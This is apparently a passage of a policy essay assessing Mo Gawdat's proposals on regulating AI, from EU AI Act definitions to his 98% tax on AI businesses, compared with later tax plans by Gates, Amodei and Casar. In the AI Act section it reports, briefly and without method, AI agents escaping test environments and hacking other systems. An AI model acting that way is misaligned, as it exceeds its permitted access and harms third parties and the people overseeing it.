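An AI system under the EU's AI Act may also adapt after release, but it doesn't have to. The inference requirement is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives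 its developer extra duties, including testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents.

Under these definitions, a chatbot marketed as advanced technological progress is still AI. Similarly, the Trump administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", but the order telling federal agencies to use the term did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

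Developers can avoid a rule more effectively by changing a product than by renaming it. A developer with more efficient methods could train a powerful model using less computing power than a regulatory threshold, though the European Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. Gawdat is right that no definition will cover everything, but his example is one of the easier cases for regulators to address.

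A more serious gap is that the Act may not cover models that are still being tested. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

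The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits poorly with an agent that broke out of a laboratory or simulation, even though the hacked systems were real. The Commission's case would be easier if the models involved were already on sale, because their developers would then have continuing duties.

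If the lawyers are right, a company could avoid the Act for as long as it kept a dangerous model in the laboratory, whatever it called the model. This is closer to Gawdat's fear that companies will carry on in secret than to his fear that they will relabel their products.

### Who should make the decisions

Bartlett, rather than Gawdat, complained that politicians don't understand technology. He called government "slow and useless at understanding a technology", and described members of Congress questioning Mark Zuckerberg about WhatsApp and holding a hearing on TikTok without grasping what it was. Gawdat answered that he was "stupid and useless at understanding governance" himself. He suggested that politicians admit they have no idea what is happening and let a technologist decide for them, or at least tell them what the possible decisions are.

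The second suggestion is much better than the first. Engineers can explain what a model might do, but how much risk to accept and who should bear it are political questions. Gawdat seemed to see this in 2025, when he complained that Californians he had never elected were making decisions on his behalf. The AI Act comes closer to his second suggestion. It sets up a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission decides how to respond.

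### Companies that asked for rules

In The Singju Post's transcript of the August 2025 interview, Gawdat accuses the industry of changing its story on regulation. He says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat before Congress with "dreamy eyes" and asked for regulation as a public relations exercise. "Now they're saying we're unregulatable," Gawdat says, but he doesn't name anyone who has said this.

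Altman's support for regulation was qualified from the start. In May 2023, the month he testified, he said OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the proposed rules. He took this back within days, but CCS Insight's *Talk of AI Dangers Overlooks Current Harms* found the statement hard to reconcile with his warnings that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. Other executives still ask for binding rules. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, Brad Smith of Microsoft calls for a legal duty to write incident reports, as makers of other products do. Gawdat would have had a stronger case if he had said that companies welcome regulation in general but resist particular rules that would burden them.

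In 2023 Gawdat said that the modern world had separated power from responsibility, so that a 15-year-old could buy a gene-editing kit and release a modified rabbit into the wild. By 2025 he was saying that nobody could hold the developer of a world-changing AI to account or tell them to stop. Most of his examples came from politics, including wars, Donald Trump's tariffs and the Epstein files. They may explain his mood, but they provide little evidence about AI companies.

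His claim is now wrong about the law in Europe, where the Commission can order a model off the market. It is more accurate about what has happened so far, since the formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI were still only planned as of 4 December 2026. The White House accord is weaker evidence against his claim because it is voluntary.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. In a question-and-answer session published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Bronwyn Howell points out that no single provider controls the whole chain behind an AI product. One group may write open-source software, another may train the model, and a third may build it into a service that the first two didn't foresee. Gawdat makes the problem harder by describing Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis as good people with no choice, because if that were true, it would be unfair to blame them for carrying on.

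### The hammer

Gawdat's most specific legal proposals came near the end of the 2025 interview, when Bartlett asked what people could do politically. Gawdat wanted them to ask governments to regulate the use of AI, not AI itself. He said a government can't regulate a hammer's design so that it drives nails without being able to kill anyone, but it can make killing someone with a hammer a crime. He proposed labeling anything AI generates and limiting surveillance. He also liked the idea of giving people copyright over their own voice and likeness. He thought the idea might be Norwegian; Denmark's government had announced a plan for it that June.

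Others had already argued for regulating use. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, argued that a model's creator can't prevent every harmful use, just as the developer of a web browser or a calculator can't, and that making creators liable would leave only large companies with well-funded legal teams able to build such tools. Howard wanted rules for risky applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Turk also wanted the law to cover uses of AI, not the technology itself. Regulating use reduces Gawdat's relabelling problem, because a law against a harmful use, such as killing someone with a hammer, doesn't have to define the tool.

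It works well when a person causes the harm. Suppose a fraudster clones a man's voice and phones his mother to ask for money. The fraudster meant to deceive her, and fraud is a crime whatever tool he used. But a labelling rule would not stop him, because he would leave the label off. To make labels hard to avoid, the law has to require the tool's maker to build them in, as the AI Act does by requiring developers to make AI-generated output detectable by machines. Such a design rule is the best way to carry out one of Gawdat's own proposals.

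The hammer comparison doesn't fit the agents that escaped from their test environments well, at least if nobody told them to hack anything. A hacking offence normally requires a person who meant to break in, and the law does not treat an agent as a person. A court could treat the company running the test as the user and ask whether it had been careless. The court would then have to examine how the company had trained the agent, what permissions the agent had and how secure the test environment was, which are mostly questions of design. Gawdat himself told Bartlett in 2023 that AI has free will and agency, which a hammer lacks.

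The two kinds of rule can also have the same effect. The speaker quoted by Fortune in September 2023 argued that legal red lines on what AI may do, with the company at risk if it crosses them, would give developers a "huge incentive" to design systems that stay within them. Gawdat could accept this with little change to his position. The law would define unacceptable results and let engineers decide how to avoid them. But punishing bad results, even if the threat deters some of them, means waiting for harm to occur, and Gawdat has criticised governments since 2023 for doing that.

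He may not hold the distinction very firmly. In both interviews he blamed the industry for ignoring its own precautions, which were to keep AI off the open internet, not to teach it to code, and not to let AI agents prompt other AIs until people knew what they were releasing. All three restrict how developers build and release AI.

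## The proposal to tax AI businesses at 98%

On 10 May 2023, Gawdat spoke to investors at the fund manager Walter Scott's conference in Edinburgh. In the edited transcript, *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness* (2023), he says he is asking governments around the world to tax AI, and that he doesn't believe they have any other power over how it develops. He didn't name a rate there, but he did three weeks later on Bartlett's podcast.

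### What he said in June 2023

In The Singju Post's transcript, Gawdat tells governments to "tax AI powered businesses at 98%". He says the tax would slow companies down "a little bit", as the pause letter had tried to do, and pay for the people who lose their work to AI. When Bartlett repeats the point about lost work, Gawdat adds that the money could instead go to people who work out how to keep AI safe.

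Later in the interview, Gawdat gave a lower rate, saying that if a company that makes soap pays 17%, one that makes AI should pay "70, 80". He didn't explain the change. He was talking off the cuff, so he probably used 98% to mean nearly everything, not as a figure he had worked out.

He also never said what the percentage applies to. A company's tax rate usually means its tax on profit, and the soap comparison suggests he meant that. But he said that AI "needs to become expensive", and a tax on sales would do that more directly. He was also unclear about who would pay. "AI powered businesses" could include a bank that answers its customers with a chatbot, but the soap comparison covers only companies that make and sell AI. A few minutes later he imagined a company that uses AI paying "a little more tax", which doesn't seem to mean 98%. Perhaps he wanted a very high tax on developers and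 a small surcharge on everyone else, though he never said so.

In Fortune's version, the tax is a stopgap that forces a temporary halt, and governments bring in regulation during the "interim months" while companies try to work around the tax. But on the podcast, Gawdat described a tax that supports people without jobs. That fits a permanent tax better, because the support has to last as long as people are out of work.

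### Profit or revenue?

The tax base matters more than whether the rate is 98% or 70%. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, so its profit before tax is 20.

| Tax rate | What the firm has left if the tax is on profit | What it has left if the tax is on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.4 | −78 |
| 80% | 4 | −60 |
| 70% | 6 | −50 |

If a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, a 98% tax on its profit of 20 would take 19.6 and leave 0.4 for the owners. The firm could still pay its staff and suppliers. A 98% tax on revenue would leave it only 2 to cover its costs, so to break even it would have to charge forty times as much and keep every customer. Even the lower rates would ruin the firm if they applied to revenue.

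Unlike this firm, a leading AI company may spend far more than it takes in. Suppose OpenAI had a quarterly revenue of $10 billion and a loss of $10.9 billion. A 98% tax on profit would raise nothing, while a 98% tax on revenue would take $9.8 billion and leave OpenAI $0.2 billion to cover costs of $20.9 billion. Investors might cover that gap once, but they would be very unlikely to do so every quarter.

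A profit tax would raise more from Google, Microsoft or the chipmaker Nvidia, but the government would have to decide which of their profits came from AI. Google makes most of its money from advertising, and it uses AI to choose advertisements. If the tax covered only a separate AI division, Google could assign costs to that division until it showed no profit. If it covered the whole company, Gawdat's proposal would take nearly all the profits of much of the technology industry.

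### Slowing AI down and paying for the damage

Gawdat assumed that a heavy tax would both slow AI and raise money. But the economist E. Cary Brown showed in 1948 that a profit tax, however high, need not slow investment if the government lets companies deduct their investment in full immediately and refunds their losses.

Take a project that costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 300 or nothing. Without tax, the company can expect 150 on average, a return of 50%. Now add a 98% profit tax with full deductions and refunds:

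1. The company spends 100 and gets 98 back from the government, so it has put in 2 of its own money.
2. If the project succeeds, the government takes 98% of the 300, and the company keeps 6.
3. If the project fails, the company loses its 2.
4. On average it gets back 3 for the 2 it put in, which is still a return of 50%.

With losses refunded at the same rate, the government would in effect hold a 98% share of each business. It would bear almost all the risk and take almost all the winnings, so any project worth doing without the tax would still be worth doing with it. In the OpenAI example, the government would refund about $10.7 billion of a $10.9 billion loss in a single quarter. Taxpayers would pay for that refund, which might surprise voters who had asked for a tax on AI.

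Without refunds, the company puts in the full 100. If the project succeeds, it pays 196 in tax on a profit of 200 and has 104 left. If the project fails, it has nothing. The average is 52, so nobody would invest. Real tax systems are somewhere in between, because they usually let companies set losses against later profits but don't pay refunds. Even with full refunds, a 98% tax would have side effects. Founders and researchers can't deduct their own effort, and a company that keeps 2 cents of every extra dollar has little reason to control its costs and a strong incentive to hide its profits.

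So Gawdat would have to choose between raising money and slowing the race. A carefully designed profit tax could take a large share of any profits without slowing the race much. A revenue tax, or a profit tax without refunds, would slow the companies that pay it, but the more it slowed them, the less it would raise. For example, if AI sales are 1,000, a 10% revenue tax that cuts sales by 10% raises 90, while a 98% tax that cuts them by 99% raises 9.8.

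That would matter less if slower AI development also meant fewer people out of work, since the government would then need less money. Cigarette duty works in roughly this way. It would be worse if the tax drove AI companies out of a country and workers there still lost their jobs to AI made abroad.

### Companies that move abroad

Bartlett objected that if Britain made AI expensive, Silicon Valley would "eat all the lunch" and developers would go wherever tax was low, as his friends in cryptocurrency had gone to Dubai and Portugal. Gawdat first asked what the alternative was, because without the tax a government would have no money for people who lost their jobs. When Bartlett said he would simply build his AI in Dubai, Gawdat conceded, "Yeah, you're right. Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" He called the problem the same prisoner's dilemma that keeps the AI race going.

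Gawdat also argued that countries that refuse to tax AI will eventually run out of resources, because the money will have gone to businesses and not to the people. This may be true, but it doesn't save the proposal, because a country that taxes AI and loses its AI companies has no money for the unemployed either. His argument gives every country a reason to want the tax, but each is still better off if another country adopts it first.

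A better answer is to tax sales where the customers live. Value added tax already works like this, and so do the digital services taxes that several countries charge on large technology companies. Since 2020, Britain has taken 2% of the revenue that search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company that moved its headquarters to Dubai would still owe this tax unless it gave up its British customers.

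But taxing at the point of sale works at 2%, and it probably wouldn't at 98%, or even at 70%. A developer facing a rate like that would either leave the market or pass the tax on, and British companies would then pay many times what their foreign rivals pay for the same AI. A bank could avoid the tax by moving the work to an office in another country. Governments that tax alone can also expect retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A modest AI tax at the point of sale is practical for one country, but a punitive one would still need an agreement between the main markets, which Gawdat thinks they are too suspicious to reach.

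### From the 98% tax to "the charity of a UBI"

In 2023 Gawdat thought the money would be needed very soon. He expected "furlough with AI within the next year", like the payments that kept workers at home during COVID, and a universal basic income (UBI) not long after. A year later, no government had started an AI furlough scheme.

By August 2025 he was more worried about what would happen after a UBI was introduced. In The Singju Post's transcript, he describes it as money the government collects in tax from "those using AI and robots to make things". He mentions no rate, and this time the tax falls on the users of AI. He worries that the people paying would resent it. He describes capitalism as hiring someone for a dollar and selling their work for two. People on a UBI produce nothing to sell, so the owners of the machines would see them only as a cost. The owners would hand over a UBI,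 he says, "and then three weeks later, give them less UBI". He compares the outcome to the film *Elysium*, in which the rich live comfortably in space and leave everyone else on a ruined Earth.

State pensions are a reason to doubt this. Most pensioners no longer produce anything for sale, yet governments find it very hard to cut their payments because pensioners vote. Gawdat's fear is more convincing for countries where the recipients can't vote, or where the state depends on a few companies that can threaten to leave. A 98% tax would create that dependence, because the more a government relied on AI companies to cover its citizens' living costs, the harder it would be to refuse the companies' demands.

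Gawdat also saw military spending as a source of money. He told Bartlett that the world spent $2.71 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, and that 10 to 12% of this would end extreme poverty, less than 4% would end hunger, and another 10 to 12% would give everyone on Earth free healthcare. The poverty claim is at least plausible, since 12% is about $325 billion, or roughly $400 a year for each of the about 800 million people in extreme poverty, many of whom live not far below the line. The healthcare claim is not plausible, because the same sum divided among everyone is about $40 per person per year, which might pay for basic clinics in the poorest countries but would fall far short of a full health service.

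Military budgets are also too small to replace wages. The whole $2.71 trillion, divided among everyone in the world, would come to about $330 each a year. If the United States abolished its armed forces and shared out the trillion dollars a year that Gawdat says it spends on them, each American would get about $245 a month. The money would help with retraining or unemployment benefit, and a government can redirect it without deciding what counts as AI. But it is even harder for a country to disarm alone than to tax AI alone, and Gawdat expects more wars.

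He seems to have stopped proposing the 98% tax. When Bartlett asked him in 2025 what people should demand of their governments, he talked about rules on the use of AI and not the tax. On 14 May 2026 he appeared on a British politics podcast to promote *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary that follows his conversations with AI researchers. In the transcript, Crooked Media's *Starmer's Survival Week w/NoJusticeMTG, plus Mo Gawdat* (2026), he proposes no AI tax. He asks which government would choose to slow down innovation and let other countries take over. He meant this as an argument against regulating AI, but it applies equally to a tax intended to slow it. He did not withdraw the 98% proposal in either interview, but it is safest to treat it as his view in 2023.

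In 2026 Gawdat proposed self-help. He said that if people learn the tools, they can build their own products and exchange them, "so that we don't have to wait for the charity of a UBI". His example was that anyone can now make a word processor in three minutes. But people who have lost their salaries need something that others will pay for, and nobody will pay much for a word processor if anyone can make one in three minutes.

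### The tax proposals of 2026

As Gawdat moved away from taxing AI, others took up the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders had called in October 2025 for a "robot tax" on large companies to help workers harmed by AI. The best-known advocate is Bill Gates. He first suggested taxing robots in February 2017, the same month the European Parliament adopted robotics rules without such a tax, according to TNW's *How Bill Gates uses AI, and why he thinks nobody is preparing*.

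Gates returned to the idea in an essay in August 2026. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the tax system favours machines because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off the cost of a robot at once. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found evidence for this in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), which estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5% and investment in equipment and software at about 5%. Gates would tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text or other data by which developers measure and sell the use of their models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he wants to make it more expensive to replace people and to help those who still lose work, which are almost the same aims as Gawdat's.

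Bill Gates has proposed a much lower tax. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) reports that he wants automated work to bear the equivalent of payroll tax, which in the United States is 15.3% of most wages, counting the employer's and the worker's shares together. An example in Fortune (2026), from an advocate of taxing the tasks that robots take over, shows how little such a tax might slow automation. A hotel replaces a housekeeper who costs $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2. Payroll tax on the housekeeper's wage would be about $4.30, so the robot would cost $6.30 an hour after tax, and the hotel would still buy it. The tax would replace the government's lost revenue, but it would change the hotel's decision only if the robot were nearly as expensive as the person. Gates himself writes that a tax would slow the move away from human labour "a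 little". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with the proposal (Fortune, 2026). Pringle's *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* (2026) reports that by November Gates was also suggesting a tax on billionaires.

Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, summarises a blog post in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says a UBI may be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies", which would include his own, or by raising capital gains tax. He doesn't want the tax to slow AI, since he expects fast growth to provide the money. To protect jobs, he prefers tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job.

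Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has put his version of an AI tax into a bill. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he says the tax would apply to an AI company's tokens or its AI revenue, whichever gives the higher figure, so that companies could not avoid it by redefining a token. The tax would start low and rise if AI caused significant job losses.

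| Proposal | Tax base | Rate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gawdat, 2023 | "AI powered businesses"; profit or revenue not specified | 98%, later "70, 80" | Slow AI; pay displaced people or fund safety work |
| Gates, 2026 | Robots and AI tokens | Equivalent of payroll tax | Slow the replacement of workers a little; fund retraining and a safety net |
| Amodei, 2026 | "Relevant companies", or capital gains | Not specified | Fund a UBI if demand for labour falls permanently |
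| Casar, 2026 | AI tokens or AI revenue, whichever is higher | Low at first, rising with job losses | Respond to mass unemployment |

Gawdat said in 2023 that mass job losses might take one year or seven, yet he wanted the full tax immediately. Casar's sliding rate would follow the damage, so it would not depend on predicting when the losses will come. But the damage would be hard to measure, because unemployment also rises in an ordinary recession, and somebody would have to decide how much of the increase was due to AI.

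In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) favor taxing AI for a different reason, which is that they see a tax as the best way to secure the public's standing as a co-owner of the technology. On that view, the tax gives the government a share and doesn't need to slow AI down. A profit tax with full refunds for losses would suit this purpose well, though at 98% the public would own nearly all of the profits and losses.

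### The case against a special tax, and an exception

Many economists object to taxing tokens because businesses use tokens to produce other things. They would rather raise the general tax on corporate profits, as Casar's interviewer pointed out to him. Suppose a clinic can process its records for $10 with AI or for $12 without it. A $3 tax on the AI raises its cost to $13, so the clinic stops using it. The clinic then spends $2 more than before, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the clinic's profit would have left it free to choose the better method. The Tax Foundation, a think tank in Washington, lists neutrality among its main principles, meaning that taxes should raise money without pushing businesses towards one way of working over another. A special rate for AI would violate that principle, whether it was 15% or 98%.

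The usual exception is for activities that harm other people, such as pollution. Economists call a tax on this harm Pigovian, after Arthur Pigou. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas apply the idea to layoffs in their paper *The AI Layoff Trap*. As Santens explains in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All…* (2026), they argue that companies are in an automation arms race they can't stop on their own, even when they know it will hurt them.

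This is close to something Gawdat said in 2025, when he pointed out that most of the American economy is consumption and that people without wages can't buy much. In a made-up example of the trap, ten companies can each save 30 by replacing one worker. Each worker who loses a job spends 50 less, spread evenly over the ten companies. A company that replaces its worker saves 30 and loses only 5 in sales, so it gains 25, while the other nine lose 45 between them. Every company has the same incentive to do this, but if all ten do, each saves 30 and loses 50 in sales.

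A tax of 45 on each replacement, equal to the harm done to the other companies, would stop this. It would still allow automation that is worth having. If a machine saved 60, the company would be 10 better off after paying the tax and bearing its own lost sales, and the ten companies together would also gain 10. A UBI could restore some of the lost spending, but each company would still profit by replacing its worker. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that a UBI would stop the layoffs, but Santens, who campaigns for basic income, disagrees. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for instance through a four-day week at full pay. Gawdat imagined something similar in 2025, with everyone keeping a job and working ten hours a week, until Bartlett reminded him that other countries would compete.

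The argument supports Gawdat on one important point, that a government can change the incentives of every company in its territory at once, without the companies having to trust each other. But it supports a different tax from his. The rate would depend on the harm caused by replacing each worker, and there is no reason to expect it to be 98%. The hotel or bank that replaces its staff would pay the tax, while an AI laboratory that replaced none of its own workers would pay nothing, however fast it was developing AI.
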